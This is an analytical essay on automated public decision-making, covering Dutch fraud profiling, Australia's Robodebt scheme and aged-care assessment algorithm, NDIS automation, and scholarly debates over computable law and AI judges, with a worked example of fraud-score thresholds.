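Even a good reviewer would miss some harms. The regulator cites a 2023 court case about a woman whose tax return the computer had selected because the authority had corrected her return for an earlier year and she had claimed high care costs relative to her income. Somebody with a chronic illness could meet both conditions year after year. Even if officials checked each return fairly and quickly, that person would still face a check every spring that healthier people rarely face. The regulator wants the tax authority to look for such repeated effects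 across years and to change the criteria that cause them.

It asked for a plan by 1 December 2025 and promised to monitor how the tax authority carried it out. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had gone further and urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

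## Australia's debt scheme and its aged-care assessment tool

Australia went further than Poland or the Netherlands and took officials out of some decisions altogether. From 2015 to 2019, its government used software to work out which welfare recipients had been overpaid and to demand the money back, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, condemned the scheme in July 2023. In November 2025, the government began using an algorithm to set the level of home care that older people receive, and told its assessors they could not overrule it.

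### How income averaging produced debts

The benefit a person could claim depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the scheme relied on tax records for whole years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people connected with the scheme, describes how it bridged the gap:

1. The software took a person's employment income for the year from tax records.
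2. It divided that figure by 26 to get an average fortnight.
3. It compared the average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit.
4. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they hadn't under-reported.
5. If they couldn't, it demanded repayment of the benefit that it put down to the missing income.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$13,000 in total. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other half and claims benefit, correctly reporting earnings of zero. Averaging assigns her A$500 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she seems to have hidden A$6,500 while on benefit. If benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software would calculate an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, and the department would bill her for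 A$2,600 that she did not owe.

A man who earned A$500 every fortnight and hid it would have the same annual total. Only fortnightly pay records could distinguish the two, and nobody had to check them before the department sent a bill. Officers had previously investigated such mismatches themselves and could ask an employer for payslips. Under the scheme, recipients had to find the evidence, which might be five years old because the debts went back to 2010–11. Someone who had lost the payslips or never opened the letter could end up with a debt by default.

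The Royal Commission found that the results were often wrong and that averaging didn't comply with the Social Security Act's method for calculating income. According to The Conversation, the Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". SBS puts the money recovered at hundreds of millions of dollars. The Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

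### The legal advice that officials kept back

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, designed the scheme. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, sought legal advice and learned in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. Yet the proposal given to the Cabinet committee that approved the scheme in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

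Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017 after public criticism, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, investigated it. Officials gave the Ombudsman a misleading account of the 2014 advice. That April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed. In September, while people still questioned whether averaging was lawful, lawyers at Social Services sought advice to justify it. *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) describes this request as one of the most significant failings the Royal Commission found in the departments' legal teams.

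The scheme ended only in late 2019. The Solicitor-General had advised the government in September that aspects of averaging were unlawful, and a university student was challenging the scheme in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The government cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid the money.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the two departments prepared the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet. It referred nobody for prosecution, partly because prosecutors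 couldn't use key admissions from the investigation in a criminal court.

### Whether a signature would have stopped it

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who said the Royal Commission's message was basically that "there should have been a human in the loop". Whether a human would have helped depends on what that person had to do. For example, an officer who had to sign the demand for A$2,600 might see the woman's annual income, the average, her reports of zero earnings, and a note that she hadn't replied. The arithmetic would be correct. An officer who only had to confirm that the department had followed its procedure would sign the demand, and would probably sign similar demands too.

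An officer who had to obtain her payslips first would have found that there was no debt. The government ordered something close to this in November 2019, when it told staff to seek "additional proof" and stop relying solely on averages. The protection comes from having to find evidence, which takes far longer than signing a decision and would have removed much of the saving that made automation attractive.

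Even careful officers would have corrected only the cases that reached them. Members of the appeals tribunal had the time and authority to examine individual debts. They rejected averaging in many decisions, Community Legal Centres Australia notes, but the department kept using it for everyone else.

Robodebt also raises a problem for institutional oversight, because officials misled both the Cabinet that approved the scheme and the Ombudsman who later examined it. Green's version of oversight would probably have done better because it requires publication, although even a public report can leave out the legal advice. Cabinet papers are secret, but any casual worker who read a public description of step 2 could have pointed out that their pay varies from fortnight to fortnight.

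### A human interview and a fixed result

The Integrated Assessment Tool became mandatory in November 2025 for older people seeking government-funded help at home. A person collects the facts and the software produces the conclusion, which reverses the usual division of work.

In Australia's aged-care assessment, an assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers, using up to 11 clinically validated tests as needed. An algorithm then assigns a funding level based on what the person can do for themselves, how well their present help meets their needs, and any complications that make their care harder than that of similar people. The eight levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A second algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait.

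Suppose the tool puts him at level 4 and the assessor thinks he needs level 5. An official called an assessment delegate formally makes the final decision. But according to internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law, the Aged Care Rules fix the criteria for each level and don't let anyone approve a different one, so the delegate can approve only level 4. Delegates can depart from the tool only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care.

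This was a late change. Guidance from May 2025 had let assessors adjust the tool's results, as HelloCare (2025) reports, and the software still had an override button in November. The department told the organisations that employ assessors that it would monitor the button's use as part of managing their contracts, although it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. Those contracts last five years and are worth A$1.5 billion in total, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. Like the Polish clerks, who left results alone because they feared having to explain a change, Australian assessors had a reason not to override the tool, and the Rules reinforced it.

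The department also prepared an answer for assessors and delegates who disagreed with a result. It explained how the algorithm worked and said that the client could request a review within 28 days. As under Robodebt, the person affected by a mistake had to seek its correction, despite knowing the least about how it had arisen.

The department cited more than 22,000 trial assessments from 2023 as evidence that the tool was reliable. But Taylor Fry, the firm that independently reviewed the trial data, had mainly considered whether the data could support a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It said it would be prudent to run such a system that way for a period before using it to determine anyone's funding. Its review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker.

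### The case for removing the override

The department's wish for "consistent and equitable outcomes" is a serious argument. Assessors work for many organisations, and two of them may judge the same person differently. If one assessor habitually adds a level, her clients could get about A$10,000 a year more than equally frail people in the next suburb. Families who know how to argue might also do better. Discretion led to unequal treatment in Kentucky, where judges applied the same default very differently from county to county.

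A fixed rule is also easier to correct, because one amendment covers everyone. The tool repeatedly failed to reflect how urgently people with motor neurone disease needed care. In June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for everyone with the disease, as Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. Individual overrides would have helped only the people whose assessors had noticed the problem.

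But a ban on overrides controls only the last step. Two assessors who disagree about whether the man can shower safely may enter different answers and so give him different levels. An assessor who can't change the result also has a reason to skew the answers, as Polish clerks could, and nobody would see it. Consistent results can also be wrong in the same way every time. According to the Hindustan Times article, the algorithm may underestimate needs related to cognition, safety and complex care. If it does, everybody with those needs would get too little support.

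The government also objects to the cost of restoring overrides. Sam Rae, the aged-care minister, said a bill to do so would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and add about five months to waiting times. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, calls these claims unsubstantiated, and the cost estimate looks high. The average gap between neighbouring levels is A$9,625 a year, so A$6 billion would pay to raise about 620,000 people by one level for a year. Only about 390,000 people had ongoing packages in June 2026, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

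If the figure covers four years, it would still mean raising about 156,000 people, or 40% of them, for the whole period. The estimate might also include people the tool turns away altogether. But if the government expected assessors to disagree with the tool that often, it had a strong reason to check the tool.

The point about waiting times is sounder in principle, because when the budget is fixed, bigger packages for some people mean longer waits for others. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help in June. But one MP told Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the previous financial year. Rae blamed this on providers' limited capacity, which suggests that lack of money wasn't the only cause of the delays.

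Neither side has shown whether assessors or the tool would choose better levels. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied made predictions worse when they overrode an algorithm, but an assessor who has just visited someone at home may know more than a judge with a few minutes for each case. The department could investigate this without restoring assessors' power to override the tool. Assessors could record the level they would have chosen while the tool's result still applied, and researchers could later compare both with the care people turned out to need.

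### Review requests and the Ombudsman's report

By mid-2026 a Senate inquiry had heard of 834 requests for internal review of the tool's decisions, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Liao gives a later total of 989, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. The department had finalised 606 of them by early June. It changed 132 decisions and upheld 92. People withdrew 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing.

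The department changed 59% of the decisions that it either changed or upheld. That share is high, but the tool's overall error rate could be far lower, because people ask for a review when they already suspect a mistake. The number of requests is no better as a measure, because someone who doesn't know how the tool reached level 4 can't easily tell whether it is wrong, and may be too ill to ask for a review.

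The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which Wilson had misled in 2017, confirmed in April 2026 that it was investigating, and published its report on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports its main finding that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The department's earlier trials and consultations had covered older versions of the tool and older legislation. The department had also failed to comply with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations. One was to provide routes to review, plain-language explanations and published algorithms, and the other was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions.

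Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, doubted that the department understood the legal framework it had created. The department had published information about the classification algorithm three weeks earlier. Anderson welcomed this but couldn't yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

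UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* reports that the department hadn't checked that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. This complicates the case for restoring overrides, because the quality of an override made on clinical grounds depends on the assessor's clinical judgement. The department would have to fix this before restoring them.

The investigation didn't test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or count how often they were wrong. Most of the public evidence of errors is individual cases. Ageing Australia, an industry body, says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint, included in the Ombudsman's report, from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Such cases are good reasons to test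 the tool, but they don't show whether it does worse than assessors would.

### Competing plans since July 2026

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, with only the governing Labor party voting against. The bill would require the tool to "support, not replace" assessors' professional judgement, and notices to clients to explain the tool's part in the decision. People assessed since November 2025 could ask for a reassessment if they thought the algorithm was wrong.

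According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, assessors could overturn a result if they believed the tool had under-identified someone's needs or priority. On that description, the override would protect people from getting too little care but would not let assessors reduce a result they thought too generous, so overrides could only add to the cost.

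Rae promised an alternative on the same day. A delegate who disagreed with a result could refer the case to the head of the department, who could exercise discretion. The minister expected this to help only a "small number of people". The government announced a new review route on 16 October and expects it to open in January 2027 for exceptional circumstances. It has also ordered an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027.

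A single office should decide hard cases more consistently than a large workforce in which everyone can override the tool. But the head of the department is also responsible for the tool, and clients benefit from referral only if their delegates use it. Delegates who have heard that the department monitors overrides may hesitate to refer many cases.

Anderson doubted that referral would be enough. The Ombudsman's report recommended a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation. A Senate committee has also called for the law to be changed immediately, according to Head Topics. The Senate's bill still needed to pass the lower house. Almost a year after the tool became mandatory, assessors still could not change its classifications.

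### Disability insurance and "evaluative determinations"

While this argument continued, the government extended automation to the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities. The scheme's cost is a major political issue. iTnews' *NDIS Commission to have a new intelligent risk engine by August* reports a forecast of more than A$50 billion a year and rising.

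The 2026 bill lets computer systems make "evaluative determinations", which, according to iTnews, include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. A computer can check someone's age without doing any of these, but deciding whether a wheelchair or a weekly therapy session is reasonable and necessary for a particular person requires judgement. Many laws let an official act only once the official is "satisfied" of something, which is a state of mind. The bill appears to let a computer's output meet that kind of condition.

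In December 2025, the agency that runs the NDIS said a new way of planning support would be fairer, more consistent and easier for participants, and promised that trained staff would always approve plans. But an internal briefing, reported by The Guardian earlier that month, suggested that staff would be unable to amend computer-generated plans. Dubbo Photo News' *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS* describes both the agency's statements and the briefing.

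The promise and the briefing could both be true. A planner might approve every plan but be unable to change any of it, and a participant then couldn't tell from the approval whether anyone had judged the plan suitable. If planners could refuse to approve a bad plan, the effect of a refusal would depend on what happened next, including whether the computer produced the same plan again.

Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that the bill allows automation where people's most basic rights are at stake and makes automated decisions harder to review. Italy's Council of State also accepted, in principle, the use of algorithms in discretionary decisions, but it required the authority to disclose the rule and let people challenge it. Santow objects that Australia would allow the automation with much weaker safeguards.

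Parliament passed the bill in August 2026 amid denials about automation (Weisenberger 2026, *Robodebt encore?*). The law also changes who is eligible and how plans and funding work (Hay 2026, *Will the New NDIS Law Leave People Behind?*). In September, Weisenberger wrote in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* that nobody had yet validated the algorithm the government plans to use for funding decisions, and that the medical-products regulator hadn't approved it. The government could still test the algorithm against experienced planners before relying on it, which would answer a question that Taylor Fry's review of the aged-care data left open.

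### A planned framework for all automated decisions

In 2023 the Royal Commission called for better legal and ethical governance of automated decisions. The government has since asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework to make such decisions fair, accurate and transparent across federal agencies. The aged-care tool and the NDIS bill both came before the general rules that might have governed them.

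The framework would need to cover more than legal authority for automation. In *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined automated cancellations of jobseekers' payments and found them unlawful. The report's subtitle, as quoted by Austaxpolicy, is "When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't". An agency therefore has to recheck its software whenever Parliament amends the law, even if the software was lawful when introduced.

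People also need to know that a computer made the decision. In January 2026, according to iTnews, Australia's information commissioner published a survey of the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they automated decisions, and they were unclear about how. Nine others mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they made any. None of the 23 had published a policy on how it used the technology.

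## The proposal to make law computable, and the fear of rule by a technical elite

Australia's aged-care rules let an algorithm settle one question about one benefit. Benjamin Alarie, a tax-law professor at the University of Toronto, has proposed a legal system in which computers make the answer to nearly every legal question available in advance, which he calls the "legal singularity". Officials would have few final decisions left to make, because the law's answer would follow once they had the facts, and the people who built the system would already have made most of the decisions.

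### A legal system with few open questions

Alarie (2016), in *The Path of the Law*, expects the change to come gradually and uses tax law to show how. Tax law relies heavily on standards, which are general tests that a court applies after the event, such as whether a transaction had any real economic substance. Complex rules that people can query beforehand would replace many of these standards. The rules would then grow more complete until they covered all of tax law and every other field, and stayed more or less stable. At that point, Alarie writes, disputes over "the legal significance of agreed facts will be rare" (quoted in Deakin and Markou, 2020, *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity*), though people could still disagree about what had happened.

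Brownsword, in *Law 3.0*, explains the idea through the distinction between an employee and an independent contractor. A courier might ride her own bicycle but wear the company's jacket. She may refuse jobs, but the company gives her fewer shifts if she refuses too many. If she is an employee, she may be entitled to holiday pay and a minimum wage, but she can't be sure of her status until a tribunal rules, perhaps years later. A developer could train a tool on reported decisions to predict how a court would classify her. At first the tool would only advise. If it gave her an 85% chance of winning, the company might settle. Later it might decide her case. If everyone could query it before signing a contract, she would know her status on her first day.

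The strongest argument for making law computable is that legal uncertainty now does more harm to people like the courier, who probably can't afford a lawyer or wait, than to the company, which can do both. Aidid and Alarie, in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Make Law Radically Better*, promise "universal legal literacy", fairer law and better ways to resolve disputes. A free and reliable answer on whether averaging was lawful would have helped the people who received Robodebt letters.

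Aidid and Alarie also have some evidence that prediction works. Markou (2026) reports in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, a critique of their 2023 book, that their models predict rulings on economic substance in American tax law with more than 90% accuracy. How impressive that is depends on how often the same side wins. If the tax authority won 80% of such cases, a tool that always predicted a win for the authority would be right 80% of the time. The cases a model gets wrong may also include those in which a court changed its approach.

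Alarie's own expectations are more modest than the name suggests. According to Chace's *Ben Alarie*, Alarie doubts that anyone will ever forecast every case, but thinks the law can move a long way in that direction. He also has a commercial interest in the idea because he runs Blue J, a tax-research company with more than 5,000 client organisations.

Others have tried to make law calculable before. Deakin and Markou trace the idea to Leibniz, who tested it on Roman law in 1669 and hoped that people in a dispute would one day say "Let us calculate". In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers worked with lawyers to turn statutes into if-then rules. These systems had only modest success, partly because experienced lawyers know much that they can't state as rules. Machine learning avoids this problem by finding patterns in past decisions.

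### Volokh's blind test for an AI judge

Volokh (2019), an American law professor, is less concerned with how a program reaches its decisions. In *Chief Justice Robots*, he argues that we should accept a program as a judge if its judicial opinions are as good as those of human judges. In his proposed test, ten average performers and the program each carry out the same ten tasks, and a panel of ten experts grades the results without knowing who produced them. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. It doesn't have to match the best judges, because there aren't enough of them to staff every courtroom.

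The program would have to write a reasoned opinion, since Volokh thinks a bare result would not be credible. It would construct the best argument for each possible outcome and choose the most persuasive one. Volokh reasons that if the expert panel finds the argument persuasive, it has concluded that the result is correct. The program should be cheap enough to help poor and middle-income litigants, and it might avoid some human prejudices.

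This was a thought experiment in 2019, when no program could write such an opinion, but it no longer looks remote. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a new republic in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state-sponsored language model, Judge.AI, applies them and can give advisory opinions beforehand. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who want judges to stick to the words of a statute, have to welcome this arrangement.

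Volokh's test is very valuable because it compares the program with real judges, whose record on bail is often poor. But an average score can hide how errors are distributed. Suppose human judges and the program each get 10% of cases wrong. Different judges make different mistakes, so litigants can point to conflicting rulings and an appeal court can choose between them. The program might make all its mistakes about the same kind of person, such as couriers who get their work through an app, in every courtroom. A panel that graded ten opinions might never see such a case.

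Volokh would first have a program draft opinions for human judges, then let it decide cases itself if judges consistently adopted its drafts. But a judge with forty cases may adopt a draft because it saves an evening's work, so a high adoption rate is as ambiguous as the low override rate in Poland's job centres. The blind panel provides better evidence, because its members have no caseload to clear and don't know which opinions the program wrote.

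Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that an AI judge is undesirable in principle, however well the technology works, because the way it reaches a decision also matters. Even a program that accurately predicted what a good judge would decide would be relying on correlations between things such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Volokh would reply that we use a reliable diagnostician's diagnoses without first asking how they were reached. The analogy is weakened by the fact that a patient's later health can show whether a diagnosis was right, while no comparable event shows whether a tribunal was right to classify a courier as a contractor.

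### Hildebrandt on prediction and judgment

The legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt has made the best-known version of the objection that predicting a judgment isn't the same as judging. In a passage that Deakin and Markou quote, she accepts that machines may become very good at simulating legal judgment, but she argues that judgment itself depends on people being able to contest any particular interpretation of the law.

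In the courier's case, her lawyer might argue that a company controls its workers if its app quietly withholds shifts from those who refuse jobs. No court has considered this argument before. A judge has to accept or reject it and explain why, and accepting it changes the law for other couriers too. A tool that only predicts outcomes can estimate how past courts would probably have reacted, which is useful to the lawyer, but it can't assess whether the argument is right.

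Hildebrandt, in *Introductory Address*, adds the constitutional argument that the gap between a rule and its execution protects people. The gap lets an independent court decide what the rule means. Without it, the legislature or the agency would be judging its own case. Many people see the gap as a defect because they think the rule of law means faithfully executing whatever rules the legislature enacts.

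Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, gives the example of a system that stops people's benefits when it flags them as probable fraudsters. Somebody set the threshold in the code in advance. The code then enacts, interprets and applies the rule all at once, and nobody outside the agency has considered what the rule should mean for someone who loses her income.

Hildebrandt separates systems whose output has legal force from tools that influence a human decision-maker, for instance through automation bias. She thinks the first kind has no future in constitutional democracies. Australia's aged-care tool, which officials can't overrule, is hard to reconcile with that forecast. The second kind worries her too, because it can change the law without anyone noticing. Legislators might start to write only rules that software can handle. That risk grows as the United Arab Emirates and the United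 States bring AI into rule-writing.

Her argument is strongest against an agency that runs its own system and leaves people no independent appeal. It applies less clearly to Volokh's AI judge, which would consider both sides' arguments and give reasons that a human court could review. But that judge would also need to be independent. In Kieffaber's republic, the state sponsors Judge.AI, and a government that dislikes a ruling might find it easier to retrain a model than to remove a judge.

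### The politics of who counts as an employee

In *Ex Machina Lex*, Markou and Deakin (2019) call a functionally complete legal system a "mirage". Legal rules never fully cover new situations, and lawyers rework legal categories as they apply them. Their main example is the line between employees and contractors. Economic and political pressures shaped it over time, and moving it changes who pays tax, who gets protection at work and how much a company's labour costs. Markou and Deakin say that automating the classification would conceal these political choices and replace the rule of law with a "rule of technology".

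To see how the concealment could happen, suppose a developer has 2,000 past decisions about employment status, most of them from before companies hired people through apps. Courts in those cases often treated workers who owned their equipment as contractors, so the model counts the courier's bicycle as evidence of contractor status. The developer has to decide whether to leave out the older cases, whether to include settlements, and whether a 55% probability is enough to call someone an employee. Each choice affects thousands of people's wages but would look like a technical detail in the documentation.

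New rulings cause another difficulty. If the highest court decides that owning a bicycle is irrelevant, the law changes for every courier, but the ruling is only one of 2,001 cases in the training data. Markou quotes Binns's observation that in machine learning "fresh data adds to, but does not overrule the model". This is a sound criticism of statistical predictors such as the one in the example, but it applies less well to a language model, which can read the new judgment and follow it. Somebody still has to decide what the language model does when two judgments conflict.

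Aidid and Alarie have answered several of these critics, and Markou sets out their replies. They point out that computational law uses the same materials as ordinary legal reasoning, namely established rules and facts. They cite research on misclassification in American federal courts as evidence that traditional reasoning already produces predictable injustices, especially for women and people of colour. Deakin and Markou describe legal reasoning as a kind of experiment, and Aidid and Alarie object that it uses real people's lives, liberty and property. They also think ordinary people have never had the predictability that critics want to protect.

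Markou accepts that legal systems are slow, expensive and unequal. He no longer rests his case on the "mirage" argument, and now argues that the legal singularity would be a mistake even if it worked, because discretion would just move into the choice of features, training data and thresholds and the handling of exceptions. Ordinary people have limited access to courts and even less to procurement processes and contracts with software vendors. Markou also defends "structured friction", his term for the time, reasons and procedures that let people challenge a decision and change the law.

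The claim about access is true of some systems but not others. Outsiders can't see the weights in COMPAS, but anyone can look up those in the Public Safety Assessment, whereas no one can inspect a bail judge's instincts. Friction, too, helps only people who can use it, so the courier who is unable to wait for a tribunal is delayed but not protected.

### Government by numbers

A government can let calculation displace legal argument without automating any court. The French legal scholar Alain Supiot argues in *Governance by Numbers* (2017) that this has been happening for decades, as governments have come to use targets and indicators for purposes that laws used to serve. People can argue about what a law means and whether someone broke it, but an official who is given a target is likely to concentrate on reaching the number. Deakin and Markou take from Supiot the idea that one function of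 law is to make technology humane, which it can't do if it becomes another technology.

The Dutch benefits scandal involved a target of this kind, because ministers wanted the campaign against fraud to pay for itself out of the money it recovered. Every euro an official reclaimed counted towards the target, whether or not the parent had been dishonest, and this did not require an algorithm.

According to Deakin and Markou, the legal scholar John Morison has a related worry that a government may see little need to consult people if it can infer what they want from data about their behaviour. But people's behaviour doesn't show what they would say after hearing the arguments. For example, data might show that people with bad backs rarely apply for retraining, even though they would if the rules allowed it.

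Theodore Porter, a historian of science, gives a less sinister explanation of why officials turn to numbers. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), he argues that they often do so because they are weak. Experts whom everybody trusts can rely on their own judgement. British actuaries told a parliamentary committee in the 1850s that sound insurance depended on such judgement, and they resisted fixed formulas. By contrast, the US Army Corps of Engineers developed strict cost-benefit rules for its dams and harbours while rival agencies and politicians were attacking its projects, and the calculations protected it from charges of favouritism.

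Porter's account fits several of the cases well. Kentucky's elected judges could point to a default when they released someone, and Australia's health department defends its care algorithm as consistent. A number is easier to defend than a judgement, so these officials had reason to want one even if they weren't arrogant technocrats. Whoever chooses how to calculate the number still gains power, and gains more when the official who uses it is afraid to depart from it.

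### Danaher on decisions that nobody can follow

The philosopher John Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure public decisions. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) he argues that such a system could lack legitimacy even if it produced better results:

1. A legitimate way of making public decisions has to let the people subject to it take part and understand it.
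2. As governments rely more on complex algorithms, people can take part less and understand less.
3. Relying on these algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher compares this with an old argument against letting the wisest rule. Even if some people know better, others can reasonably refuse to submit to a superiority they cannot assess. He thinks the problem is hard to avoid. In the passage that Deakin and Markou quote, he doubts that people can "meaningfully participate" while keeping the benefits of these systems. A human who understood every step might slow the system so much that it was no longer worth having.

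The argument directly challenges Alarie, who expects the completed legal system to be "beyond the complete understanding of any person" (quoted in Deakin and Markou). Nobody understands the whole of tax law today either. Most people need to understand only the part that affects them, and they rely on an adviser for that. But the adviser can usually trace a tax bill back to a rule that somebody enacted, and a member of parliament can propose to repeal that rule. When a score combines hundreds of factors, there may be no single rule to repeal.

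So Danaher's objection seems to apply less to a program that writes full opinions than to a simple-looking fraud score. The opinion at least gives the losing side reasoning to challenge. It could still mislead them, since a persuasive program can write a convincing justification for a bad decision, as human judges can.

### How discretion reaches the designers

The public-administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how power moves inside an agency in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). They studied Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. As these agencies computerised, caseworkers first lost part of their discretion to the screen in front of them and then largely disappeared from routine decisions. Three of the cases already described correspond roughly to the stages:

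| Stage | What officials do | Who has the discretion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street-level | Meet people and decide their cases | Mainly the official | The welfare offices Lipsky described |
| Screen-level | Enter answers and accept or refuse a result | The official, within limits that designers set | Polish job centres |
| System-level | Answer questions and deal with complaints | Mainly those who turn the law into software | Robodebt |

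Suppose a law gives a larger grant to students who live away from home. A student sleeps at her parents' house three nights a week and rents a room for the other four. A caseworker would once have decided whether she qualified. Now a software designer must decide which address database the software uses and what happens when two databases disagree. These choices affect every student with two addresses, whereas the caseworker's decision affected only one. The designer may well treat this as a question about data and never ask a lawyer.

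Bovens and Zouridis found that a design office now produced the routines that Lipsky's frontline officials had devised for themselves. But the Dutch agencies made huge numbers of fairly simple decisions, so their experience doesn't show that the same must happen everywhere. Allegheny County's call screeners, for example, kept a good deal of discretion after they received the score.

In *Learning Like a State* (2020), Marion Fourcade and Jeffrey Gordon describe a "dataist state", which governs by collecting data and learning from it. They argue that it may be less accountable than the older kind of state, despite promising more transparency. One reason is that the available data start to drive policy. An agency that holds detailed records on benefit claimants and very few on wealthy tax evaders will find it much easier to build a tool for catching claimants, whichever group costs the public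 more. The other reason is that private firms get access to government data and take over public functions, so companies that voters can't remove make some of the choices.

Jenna Burrell and Fourcade, in *The Society of Algorithms* (2021), call the people with technical control over such systems a "coding elite". They mean an occupational class whose power reaches well beyond government and depends partly on the labour of people with far less power. "Computational elite" covers only those who shape public decisions, but it also includes people who have never written code.

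The broader membership matters because coders made few of the most important choices in the cases so far. Senior officials and ministers chose income averaging for Robodebt. Legislators, who had to face voters, set Kentucky's cut-off for release without money bail. For some of the Dutch tax authority's selection tools, nobody had recorded who chose the criteria or why. The idea that a small group of technicians runs the state doesn't fit this evidence very well. Often a manager made a consequential choice, a programmer carried it out, and neither had to explain it to the people it affected.

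### Two thresholds for one fraud score

A small calculation shows what sort of choice this can be. Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. A model gives each claim a risk score, and the agency investigates every claim above a threshold. It is considering two:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 160 | 100 |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 40 | 100 |
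| Honest people flagged | 980 | 196 |
| Total investigations | 1,140 | 296 |
| Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | 14% | 34% |
| Share of all claims sorted correctly | 89.8% | 97.0% |

The lower threshold catches 60 more frauds but also puts 784 more honest people under investigation, or about 13 for every extra fraud. The model is the same in both columns, so understanding it better won't help us choose between the thresholds. Accuracy won't help either, because the most accurate policy is to flag nobody, which would be right 98% of the time and catch no fraud.

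The thresholds can be compared in money, but the result depends on which costs are counted. Suppose each fraud costs €2,000 and each investigation takes €100 of staff time. The lower threshold then saves another €120,000 and requires 844 more investigations, which cost €84,400, so the agency comes out €35,600 ahead if only its own costs are counted. But if the agency suspends payments during an investigation, and we value the worry and late rent at €100 for each honest person, the cost rises by €78,400 and the lower threshold loses €42,800. Whoever decides whether to include that €100 therefore decides the policy, and choosing €100 rather than €20 or €1,000 is also a judgement about how much a claimant's distress matters.

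An official who makes the final decision on each flagged claim can't correct this choice of threshold. Even if she judges every claim perfectly, she can clear an honest person only after the investigation has begun. She also sees the files one at a time, and none of them shows that 784 of these people would not have been investigated under the other threshold.

Or perhaps nobody makes the choice deliberately. If the agency has enough staff for about 300 investigations, somebody will set the threshold to produce about 300 flags. The staffing decision then determines how many honest people come under suspicion. If the agency later hires more investigators, it may lower the threshold to keep them busy.

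### How much of this is new

Economists, actuaries and statisticians influenced government long before machine learning, as Porter's history shows. Legislators also routinely set numerical cutoffs. A pension age treats people born a day apart differently, and few people regard it as rule by a technical elite. On this view, a fraud threshold is ordinary administration.

This is partly right, but everyone knows what a pension age is and which side of it they are on, which is usually not true of a fraud threshold. A risk score exists only inside the agency's model. If the agency retrains the model, a claimant's score can rise from 68 to 73 and cross a threshold of 70, although neither she nor the threshold has changed. Parliament can't debate such a threshold the way it debates a pension age unless someone first explains what the score measures.

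Another reply is that the critics idealise law. Jennifer Cobbe, whose argument Deakin and Markou summarise, says that law has historically entrenched the power of capital and protected established interests from challenge. If so, replacing legal reasoning with calculation isn't obviously a loss for the people legal reasoning has failed. But Cobbe also criticises legal AI, because she expects it to make law do these things more effectively. A model trained on a century of decisions in favour of employers would probably favour employers too, more quickly and cheaply than the courts did. Her argument therefore doesn't support leaving everything to judges, and it gives Alarie little support either.

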